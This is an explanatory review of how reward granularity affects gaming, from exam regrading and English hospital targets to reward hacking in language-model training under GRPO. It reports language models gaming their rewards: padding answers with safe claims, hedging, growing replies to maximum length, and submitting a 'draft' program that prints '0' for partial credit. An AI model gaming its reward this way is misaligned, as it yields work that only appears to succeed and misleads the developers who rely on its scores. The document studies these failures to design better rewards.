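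The authorities then stopped schools from regrading papers that had just missed the pass mark, and moved the marking to central sites. The manipulation disappeared although the cutoffs remained. Teachers knew from the pass mark which scores were worth changing, but they could change them only while they controlled the marking. A finer reward would have left the marking in their hands. If each extra mark had counted towards a university place, for example, teachers who wanted to help their students would have had a reason to inflate every paper.

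### Ratings by supervisors in Pakistan

Outside marking protects the score but doesn't encourage work the test doesn't cover. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, tested an alternative in 230 Pakistani private schools. Some teachers received pay rises based on their pupils' test scores, others received rises based on a manager's opinion of their work, and a control group all received the same rise.

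Both kinds of performance pay raised test scores by similar amounts. But Andrabi and Brown found that pupils did worse on outcomes outside the tests when their teachers' pay depended on test scores than when it depended on managers' judgments. Teachers judged by managers came to work more often, while the quality of teaching fell among those paid for scores. The economists attributed most of these effects to noise in the measures and to the gap between what the measures rewarded and what schools wanted.

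Managers can notice things that a test misses, so a teacher who wants a good rating can't neglect the rest of the job. Making the test score finer or coarser wouldn't create that incentive. In Tanzania, Mbiti and colleagues found no harm to science, which earned teachers no bonus, but they measured it with another test, so the result doesn't rule out harm to other things that schools value.

Managers' opinions have weaknesses too, such as favouritism and the Chinese civil servants' tea-making. In *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers*, Andrabi and Brown (2019) planned to check whether principals favoured teachers they knew socially or discriminated by gender. They also randomly varied how often principals observed certain teachers, to see whether more frequent observation made ratings more accurate and teachers more diligent.

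### Gaming under English hospital targets

From 2001, the English health service publicly rated each trust, a public body that runs a group of hospitals or an ambulance service, from zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 measures into one score, and a few key targets counted most. Managers of trusts with poor ratings faced public shaming and could lose their jobs.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes dramatic improvements in the official figures. The share of patients spending more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, hardly anyone in England had waited more than a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use England's star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 per cent.

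Some of the reported improvement was not real. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. In some records, a spike in the number of responses at eight minutes suggested that staff had rewritten times between eight and nine minutes. The services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

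Hospitals found ways to meet their targets without improving care:

- Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.
- Some drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period in which the government measured performance.
- Some met a target for finding emergency patients a bed by moving their trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.
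- One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up visits. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

A finer measure would help with some of this. Changing a recorded response time from 8 minutes 30 seconds to 7 minutes 59 turns a failure into a success, but it would improve a service's average over 1,000 calls by only about 0.03 seconds. However, using an average would give staff a reason to slightly reduce every recorded time. It also wouldn't have protected the eye patients, because the hospital could still have shortened the average wait for new appointments by neglecting visits that weren't included in the measure.

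Patients also remembered longer waits than hospitals reported. In 2004–05, officials recorded that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically audited the figures, even though the trusts being assessed supplied much of the data. They couldn't say how much of the improvement was real, and they recommended regular audits and less predictable monitoring.

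### A cutoff that may have saved lives

Later evidence on the four-hour target is much more favourable. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) studied 24.7 million emergency visits in England between April 2011 and March 2013. By then hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95 per cent of emergency patients within four hours. A hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about 300 dollars for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

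The researchers had no data from before the four-hour target or from hospitals without one, but there was a large spike in departures just before four hours. They fitted a smooth curve to the waiting times well below and well above four hours to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. They then estimated admissions, costs and deaths in a similar way.

Estimated by this method, the target shortened visits by an average of 21 minutes for patients in the affected range. Patients whom hospitals moved to within the target time left about an hour sooner. The share of affected patients who died within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent. The IFS, a London research institute to which Hoe and Stoye belonged, reported that these estimates implied about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

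To achieve this, hospitals admitted about 12 per cent more of the affected patients than they otherwise would have, yet those patients as a whole received no more inpatient treatment. Gruber and colleagues conclude that many of the extra admissions served only to end the patient's recorded wait. The extra admissions raised the government's costs by about 5 per cent.

Shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, seem to have saved the lives. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where the target cut waiting times most. When a hospital's wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount.

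The method works only if hospitals did not choose which patients to hurry based on their chances of survival. The patients hurried to meet the target were similar in age to those who still stayed longer than four hours, and about as likely to have arrived by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the target look less effective than it was. The final digits of the recorded times suggest that staff falsified less than 1 per cent of them. But the clock starts when a patient enters the department, so the data exclude any time spent waiting in an ambulance outside.

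Bevan and Hood's evidence ends in 2004, before hospitals had installed the computer systems that later tracked each patient's wait, so record-keeping may have improved afterwards. The studies also measure different things. Gruber and colleagues estimate only the effect of the incentive at the four-hour mark in hospitals that already had those systems and extra staff, not the effect of the whole policy since 2001.

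The four-hour target could save lives even though four hours has no special medical significance, because the honest way to meet it was to deal with patients sooner, which helps them however long they have already waited. By contrast, a teacher who changes a 64 to a 65 may win a pupil a diploma without teaching the pupil anything. The hospital benefit may not carry over to every health system. When Australian hospitals adopted four-hour rules, overcrowding fell, but Open Forum reports that researchers couldn't say whether fewer patients died within 30 days.

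The fine for missing the four-hour target was also the same for a stay of five hours as for one of twelve, so it gave hospitals no reason to hurry patients who had already stayed longer than four hours. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, cites English data in which waits much longer than four hours noticeably increased deaths among admitted patients. Black uses this to argue for keeping the target, but it is also a reason to add a finer-grained penalty that rises with each further hour.

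## Evidence that coarser rewards reduce reward hacking in language models

Several research teams have trained the same language model on coarser and finer rewards and compared the results. Most found less reward hacking with the coarser reward, but few changed only the number of reward levels.

### How a score trains a model

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that two methods, PPO and GRPO, dominate the current training of language models. Most of the evidence on coarse and fine rewards comes from GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which works like this:

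1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A checker or reward model scores each answer.
3. The training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. The procedure makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

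If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five answers to a maths problem, three right and two wrong. The average score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives 0.82 for each right answer and −1.22 for each wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation lets prompts with different ranges of scores count equally.

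It also magnifies trivial differences. Suppose a reward model scores eight answers to one prompt. The table shows their advantages under the exact scores and under scores rounded to one decimal place.

| Scores | Advantages from exact scores | Advantages after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0, four at 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Four at 0.70, four at 0.72 | −1 and +1 | 0 for all eight |
| Four at 0.70, three at 0.72, one at 0.90 | −0.51, −0.20 and +2.62 | −0.38 for seven, +2.65 for one |
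| Four at 0.74, four at 0.76 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |

With exact scores, a gap of 0.02 between two answers trains the model as strongly as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. Rounding turns 0.70 and 0.72 into a tie, so the model learns nothing from the difference. Small gaps have much less effect when one answer is clearly better than the rest, because the large gap outweighs them. Rounding doesn't help when the scores fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as 0.74 and 0.76 do.

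These small gaps do harm when they follow a pattern, whereas random gaps would cancel out over thousands of prompts. For example, a reward model that slightly favours long answers would push the language model towards longer answers in every group whose answers otherwise score the same.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and describes how it leads image generators to hack their rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyzes a similar case in language models doing multi-step tasks. Developers sometimes add a small bonus for intermediate progress. When every attempt at a task fails, the rewards differ only in this bonus, and GRPO scales up those small differences until they count as much as the difference between success and failure.

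According to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), developers can also prevent training from collapsing in such cases without making scores coarser, either by leaving out the division or by dropping groups in which every attempt fails. Leaving out the division reduces the influence of small differences. The gap of 0.02 then produces advantages of only ±0.01, compared with ±0.5 for the gap between right and wrong.

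The effect of a coarser reward also depends on how many answers are in the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards keeps the sign of the difference between them and discards its size. Even a continuous score then works like a win or loss, so a coarser score changes the training only if it creates a tie or reverses the order.

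### Different scores for equally good answers

A good reward model should give better answers higher scores and equally good answers the same score. The researchers behind *Discretizing Reward Models* call the first ability discriminative ability and the second specificity. Oversensitivity is a lack of specificity. If $\epsilon$ is the largest gap that still counts as a tie, then for two answers $a$ and $b$

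$$D(\epsilon)=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\epsilon \mid a\text{ is better}\big)$$

$$\text{Spec}(\epsilon)=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon \mid a\text{ and }b\text{ are equally good}\big)$$

One test gave Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" with six correct names and two wrong ones. It scored Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8. If gaps of up to 3 points count as ties, Skywork V1 ranked the correct name higher in 83 per cent of the pairs with one correct and one wrong name, but it tied only 25 per cent of the pairs in which both names were correct or both were wrong.

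A continuous scorer can't perfectly separate good answers from bad ones and also give equally good answers the same score. Suppose good answers deserve 1 and bad ones 0, and the reward model adds an error to each score, with all errors between -0.5 and 0.5 equally likely. Every good answer then scores above every bad one, but two good answers almost never get exactly the same score. Treating small gaps as ties makes equally good answers tie more often, but it also turns some real differences into ties.

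| Use of the scores | Better answer wins | Equally good answers tie | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Gaps up to one-third of a point count as ties | 94% | 56% | 75% |
| Gaps up to two-thirds of a point count as ties | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| Pass/fail with a cutoff at 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers proved that no tolerance raises the average for continuous scores above five-sixths. The perfect pass/fail result depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff at 1 instead of 0.5, half the good answers would fail, and the two answers would get different scores in half of all pairs of good answers.

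Real reward models sometimes make larger errors, and then no cutoff is perfect. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point, the best cutoff ranks the better answer higher in 71 per cent of pairs and ties 73 per cent of equally good pairs, an average of 72 per cent. Continuous scores average at most 68 per cent. The researchers proved that the best cutoff always has a higher average than continuous scores, though its advantage approaches zero as the reward model's errors approach zero.

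That proof gives the two abilities equal weight. In the same example, exact scores rank the better answer higher in 92 per cent of pairs, far more often than the cutoff does. A developer who cares mainly about telling good answers from bad ones might reasonably keep the exact scores.

### Grouping scores that are close together

Developers rarely know what score separates bad answers from good ones, so *Discretizing Reward Models* describes an algorithm that groups similar scores. The algorithm scores each answer four times, each time switching off a random 2 per cent of the reward model's network, and uses the variation to estimate how uncertain the score is. Two answers can share a group only if their scores are likely enough to be within a chosen distance of each other. The algorithm then gives each group a whole-number reward according to its rank.

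For Skywork V1, the researchers let two answers share a group only if there was at least an 80 per cent chance that their scores were within 10 points of each other. Suppose two answers score −1 and −8, each with a standard deviation of 2. The chance is 86 per cent, so they can share a group. If the second answer scores −12 instead, the chance is 36 per cent and they go in separate groups.

If the standard deviation of each score is 5 instead of 2, the chance for the answers at −1 and −8 drops to 66 per cent, and their scores also stay separate. More uncertainty therefore leads to fewer merged scores, whereas it seems that a method meant to ignore unreliable differences should merge more. Scoring each answer three, eight or 12 times instead of four made almost no difference to the results. The results may depend mostly on the chosen distance, which the researchers set by hand using 13 prompts.

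They tested the algorithm on a public set of prompts that each have several equally good answers. They also tried a much simpler method, which passes every answer above the median score and fails the rest. Each table cell shows discriminative ability, then specificity, in per cent.

| Reward model | Original scores | Grouped scores | Split at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 | 67.6 / 60.4 |
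| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 96.0 / 50.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 | 66.5 / 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 85.4 / 56.0 | 65.7 / 58.7 |

Grouping raised the average of the two measures for all four reward models, while the median split lowered it for all four. A median split passes half the answers however many are good, so it often separates equally good answers and puts good ones together with bad ones. But on a stricter test, which requires every good answer to outscore every bad one, grouping lowered Skywork V1's score from 99 to 75 per cent and GRM's from 83 to 35.

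### A planted preference for hedging

These measures describe only the scores. To test what a model learns from the scores, the researchers trained reward models with a known flaw. Most of the training examples taught them to prefer answers that followed instructions correctly, but the remaining 10 or 20 per cent taught them to prefer hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The researchers then used these reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on either the original or the grouped scores.

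With the 20 per cent mixture and the original scores, the model at first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. When asked to solve a riddle, it soon wrote "You could be a Casino possibly". With grouped scores, it hedged less and kept most of its skill at following instructions. On the same riddle, it settled on "I am a Casino".

The researchers also tried clipping, which limits the most extreme scores but keeps the fine scale in between. This worked well with the 10 per cent mixture but very badly with the 20 per cent one. Clipping leaves small score differences between ordinary answers, and those are enough for GRPO to teach a habit like hedging.

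Planting a flaw makes the cause of the hacking clear, but coarser rewards are well suited to reducing this particular flaw. The preference for hedging was weaker than the preference for correct answers, so merging close scores could remove much of it. A reward model with a strong bias would still put the favoured answers in a higher group.

### Training with real reward models

*Discretizing Reward Models* also compares original and grouped scores from the four real reward models. The researchers trained the same Llama model on both kinds of score from each reward model, with either a weak or a strong penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour (a KL penalty). They tested the trained models on following instructions, school maths and harder maths, which gave 24 comparisons. Grouped scores did better than the original scores in 10 comparisons and about as well in the other 14.

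The researchers counted a difference only if it exceeded one standard deviation across three training runs. This threshold isn't strict, and it can miss large losses when results vary a lot between runs. The table shows scores on MATH, the harder maths test, where the model scored 47.2 before training.

| Reward model | Weak penalty: original | Weak penalty: grouped | Strong penalty: original | Strong penalty: grouped |
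|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Under the strong penalty, grouping Skywork V2's scores lowered the result by 18 points. This counts as a tie because one run collapsed, which raised the standard deviation to 28 points. The collapsed model answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. Some runs on the original scores failed the same way, so grouping didn't cause the problem, but it didn't reliably prevent it either.

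The strong penalty weakens the incentive to chase reward without changing how fine-grained the scores are. For three of the four reward models, moving from the weak penalty to the strong one improved the MATH score by more than grouping did. With GRM, for example, the strong penalty alone raised the score by 9.0 points and grouping alone by 6.4. With the fourth, ArmoRM, the strong penalty hardly helped, while grouping roughly doubled the score.

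All these runs started from the same model and used GRPO, which magnifies small gaps in reward. Grouping may help less with a method that doesn't, and the researchers didn't test one. They warn that coarser rewards may slow learning and so lower the best performance a model can reach. Training took about 15 per cent longer with grouping because the reward model had to score every answer several times.

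### A pass/fail reward for factual accuracy

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried to stop language models from making things up. Their reward was 1 if a checking model found no contradiction between an answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. They compared it with VeriScore, a continuous reward that splits an answer into separate claims and measures the share that the pages support, and with another model's rating of the answer's general quality from 0 to 10. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

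| Training reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | Average on ten general tests | Open-ended writing (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| General quality, 0–10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Pass/fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

The two factual rewards reduced false claims in long answers by similar amounts, but VeriScore harmed open-ended writing much more. The pattern was milder in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7 to 38.4 under VeriScore and rose to 43.0 under the pass/fail reward.

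Models learned to raise their VeriScore by adding true but irrelevant facts and by keeping to statements too general to be wrong. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, eight of them true. Adding ten true claims raises its VeriScore from 0.8 to 0.9 without correcting either false claim. Under the pass/fail reward, the answer fails until the model removes or corrects both false claims.

The pass/fail reward encouraged models to drop doubtful claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The reward also counted "I don't know" as a pass, and the trained model declined to answer 55 per cent of the time on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. These refusals account for much of the fall in wrong answers, and they result from counting "I don't know" as a pass rather than from the reward having only two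 levels.

Chen and colleagues also found that models could game the pass/fail reward. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, because such answers contain almost nothing to contradict. Tripling the penalty fixed this.

The main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, because the two rewards also checked facts differently. VeriScore checked whether the web pages supported each claim, while the pass/fail checker assessed the whole answer at once and checked only for contradictions. A true claim that the web pages didn't mention could therefore lower VeriScore without affecting the pass/fail reward. The pass/fail checker also received more text from the web pages.

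Two smaller experiments come closer. In one, Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a cutoff at 0.5, and the quality of the writing still suffered. Padding could still earn a pass under this cutoff. An answer with 4 true claims out of 10 fails, but adding 3 safe claims brings it to 7 out of 13, which passes.

The other experiment used the same checking model and web pages but replaced the pass/fail judgment with a rating from 0 to 10. The model in training learned to exploit the checker's bias toward certain writing styles. This is the best evidence in the study that a finer scale made hacking easier. However, the instructions changed along with the scale, as they did when the home-repairs platform replaced stars with thumbs. In the pass/fail version, the checker judged whether the answer contradicted the documents, while in the rating version it rated its confidence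 that the answer contained no error.

### A win-or-lose reward for a chat companion

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to be empathetic. Unlike factual accuracy, empathy has no single right answer, because the best reply depends on the person. One of their reward models, WorldPM, had learned from its training data to score long replies higher. When they trained the chatbot on those scores, its replies soon grew to the maximum length.

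They then used WorldPM to estimate the probability that each reply was better than a good reference reply. With that probability as the reward, the hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Converting the probability into a win or loss delayed the hacking further.

Suppose all the replies in a group would probably beat the reference, with probabilities from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.97 for the longest. Under the continuous reward, GRPO scales these small gaps up into full-sized advantages, which push the chatbot towards longer replies. Under the win-or-lose reward, all the replies get the same reward, so the chatbot learns nothing from their length. Padding still raises the reward when a reply is just short of beating the reference, which may be why the coarser reward delayed the hacking without removing the incentive for it.

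A coarse reward failed in another part of the same project. Zhang and colleagues also gave the chatbot a reward with only two levels, based on whether a judging model classified a reply as human-sounding. The first version of the judge was right 91 per cent of the time on test examples, but it was given each reply without the conversation before it, so the chatbot learned to write natural-sounding replies that made little sense in context. A judge that was given the whole conversation worked better.

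### Partial credit for computer code

Developers usually check a program by running it on a set of tests. They can reward only programs that pass every test, or give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Since both rewards use the same tests, comparing them isolates the effect of coarseness better than comparing VeriScore with the pass/fail factual reward.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three small models on about 3,500 programming problems and varied only the reward. They trained all three with GRPO, and one of them also with RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of 403 new problems that each model solved.

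| Model and method | One attempt: all tests | One attempt: partial credit | 16 attempts: all tests | 16 attempts: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit gave no reliable advantage. With 16 attempts, it scored about two points lower in every row of the results, a difference of only about eight problems. It sped up early learning under GRPO, but less so under RLOO. Giving more credit for difficult tests didn't help, and neither did starting with partial credit and switching to the stricter reward a third of the way through training.

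Li and colleagues examined 392 cases in which no attempt passed every test, and found that the number of tests passed was a poor measure of how close a program was to being correct. Partial credit should be most useful in such cases, because a pass/fail reward teaches the model nothing. In one problem, a program with a crude method passed 84 per cent of the tests before running out of time. Another attempt took the right approach and needed only a small correction, but it passed fewer tests, so training made the model less likely to produce it.

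They asked another language model to sort the failed programs into those that a small correction could fix and those with the wrong approach. In 57 per cent of cases, partial credit made at least one program with the wrong approach more likely and at least one fixable program less likely. These effects largely cancelled out, so training brought the model little closer to a correct program.

This is better evidence that finer scores can be uninformative than that they encourage gaming, since a slow program may be an honest attempt. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a clearer case of gaming. Qwen3-4B was trained to write Lua programs, with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model often ignored the problem, called its answer a "draft" and submitted a program that just printed "0". It ended up solving fewer problems than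 a model trained without the partial reward.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer from a program that runs earns 0.2, and a crash earns 0. If an honest attempt at a hard problem is correct 10 per cent of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, and crashes otherwise, its average reward is 0.18. A program that just prints "0" gets 0.2 every time. Without partial credit for running, the honest attempt averages 0.10 and the program that prints "0" gets nothing.

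*PAPO* (2026) reports that training only on scores for a model's reasoning process also led to reward hacking. In the Lua experiment, the problem was that any program that ran could earn the middle reward of 0.2. Li and colleagues used many more reward levels but gave credit only for passing tests, and their models performed almost as well as those trained on the all-or-nothing reward.

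## Evidence that pass/fail rewards cause their own failures in language models

A pass/fail reward leaves out small differences that a model could exploit, but it also leaves out some that matter. An honest "I don't know" usually scores the same as a confident mistake, and a near miss scores the same as nonsense.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess scores $p$ points on average, so guessing beats saying "I don't know" even when $p$ is very small. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps to explain why models state falsehoods so confidently. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew,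 it gave three different wrong dates.

Nine of the ten popular tests examined in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods. A finer scale therefore discourages guessing only if it scores honest uncertainty above a confident mistake.

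Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above $t$, the right penalty is $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 3 points.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average.

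| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it always guesses | Score if it admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 60 |
| 1 point | 28 | 60 |
| 3 points | −44 | 60 |

The same scores have a similar effect in training. Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question: one is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". Under a pass/fail reward, GRPO gives the right answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, so it discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. With a 3-point penalty for wrong answers, "I don't know" gets +1.38 and each wrong answer gets −0.57.

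This remedy needs only three levels, so it is still a coarse reward. The reward for "I don't know" matters more than the number of levels. When Chen and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a pass, their model often declined to answer.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used a continuous reward to deal with guessing. Their model gives an answer and states how confident it is, from 0 to 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

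$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. A right answer earns 1 point at full confidence and 0.75 at 50 per cent confidence. A wrong answer loses 1 point at full confidence and 0.25 at 50 per cent. A model with probability $p$ of being right does best by stating $p$ as its confidence, which earns $p^2$ on average. The reward therefore encourages the model both to find the answer most likely to be right and to report its confidence honestly.

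The penalty must have a limit. The logarithmic score, another common way to grade forecasts, has none, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that a model could exploit it by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. An honest answer with an even chance of being right earns −0.19 on average under that rule, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more, on average, than any honest answer with less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right.

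Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.37 means a gap of 37 percentage points.

| Training reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
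|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Pass/fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass/fail plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests, pass/fail training made the model's confidence less reliable than before training, while the combined reward made it more reliable. In a second experiment on maths problems, the two rewards gave almost the same accuracy, but the combined reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

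The model also reasoned about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but this explains little of the improvement. When the researchers asked the model trained on pass/fail rewards to do the same, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Developers can also keep the pass/fail reward and train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. This reduced the error on HotpotQA to 0.07 and did as well as the combined reward on maths, but it requires running two large models. Neither method fully solves the problem on unfamiliar tasks. An error of 0.21 is still large, and even after training on the combined reward, the model sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

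### Groups that teach nothing

If every answer in a group passes or every answer fails, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. For a group of $n$ answers that each have a probability $p$ of passing, the chance of this is

$$p^n+(1-p)^n$$

If each answer has a probability $p$ of passing, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same reward is less than 1 per cent when $p$ is 50 per cent, 66 per cent when $p$ is 5 per cent, and 92 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent. Very easy problems waste just as many groups of answers as very hard ones.

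Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes this happening in real training runs. In one run, a 32-billion-parameter model made eight attempts at each of a set of hard competition maths problems, and in about 70 per cent of the training steps every attempt failed. Verma almost cancelled the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. In another run, the task was so far beyond the model that the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps.

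This failure can get worse as a model improves, because the model starts to solve the easier problems every time while still failing the hardest ones. The reward then levels off, just as it would if the model had learned all it could. To tell the two cases apart, Verma recommends tracking the share of groups in which every answer gets the same score.

Developers can recover some of the lost signal without a finer reward. They can choose problems that the model solves some of the time, or discard groups with identical scores and generate new ones, which takes more computing.

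### Partial credit and hybrid rewards

Partial credit separates answers that would all fail under a pass/fail reward, but it can also reward a model for something easier than answering correctly. Verma trained a small model to answer questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward started with the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, added a bonus for using the retrieved text, and took off points for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands.

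The model learned to score well on its search habits without answering well. During training, its reward reached about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on separate tests fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Many early tests in the project used only about 36 questions per dataset, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

Verma stopped the hacking by multiplying the bonus and penalties by a factor that was zero for an answer with no overlap and rose smoothly to 0.73 for a perfect one. Good search habits were therefore rewarded only if the answer was at least partly right. Rewarding only overlap also failed, because the model searched far too often and training eventually collapsed. Verma warns that the multiplier doesn't help on very hard tasks. If almost every answer is completely wrong, the factor stays near zero and the model again has nothing to learn from.

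Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tried changing the reward during training. Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B on school maths problems with four rewards:

- The hard reward gave 1 point for a right answer, and 0.2 for a wrong one in the requested format.
- The continuous reward combined closeness to the right number with measures of fluency, reasoning style and consistency.
- One hybrid started with the continuous reward and gradually switched to the hard one between steps 50 and 150.
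- The other hybrid made the same switch in reverse.

After 200 steps, the model trained on the hard reward solved 40 per cent of the test problems, the one trained on the continuous reward solved 28 per cent, and the two hybrids each solved 33 per cent. Sahoo notes that a model can raise parts of the continuous reward by adding words like "first" and "second" without reasoning any better.

The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the hybrids learned faster and more stably than the other rewards. Neither hybrid reached its best accuracy sooner than the continuous reward did, and both were less stable by Sahoo's measure.

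Sahoo's experiment gave each reward one training run and 100 test problems, so the 12-point gap between the hard and continuous rewards could be due to chance. The scores were also surprisingly low. Verma measured 81.7 per cent for Qwen3-4B on the same set of school maths problems before any training, so something else in Sahoo's setup may have held the model back. The continuous reward measured different things from the hard one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of reward levels. Still, neither this experiment nor the earlier one on computer code found a benefit from starting with partial credit and switching to a stricter reward.

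### Losing different ways to be right

A pass/fail reward gives the same score to a model that always repeats one correct answer and to a model that finds many. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examined why training often makes a model lose this variety. Several studies have found that after training, a model is more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. In Verma's results, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points while success within 64 attempts fell by about three.

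In theory, a penalty for drifting from the starting model should protect variety. If $a(y)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$, $v(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$a(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

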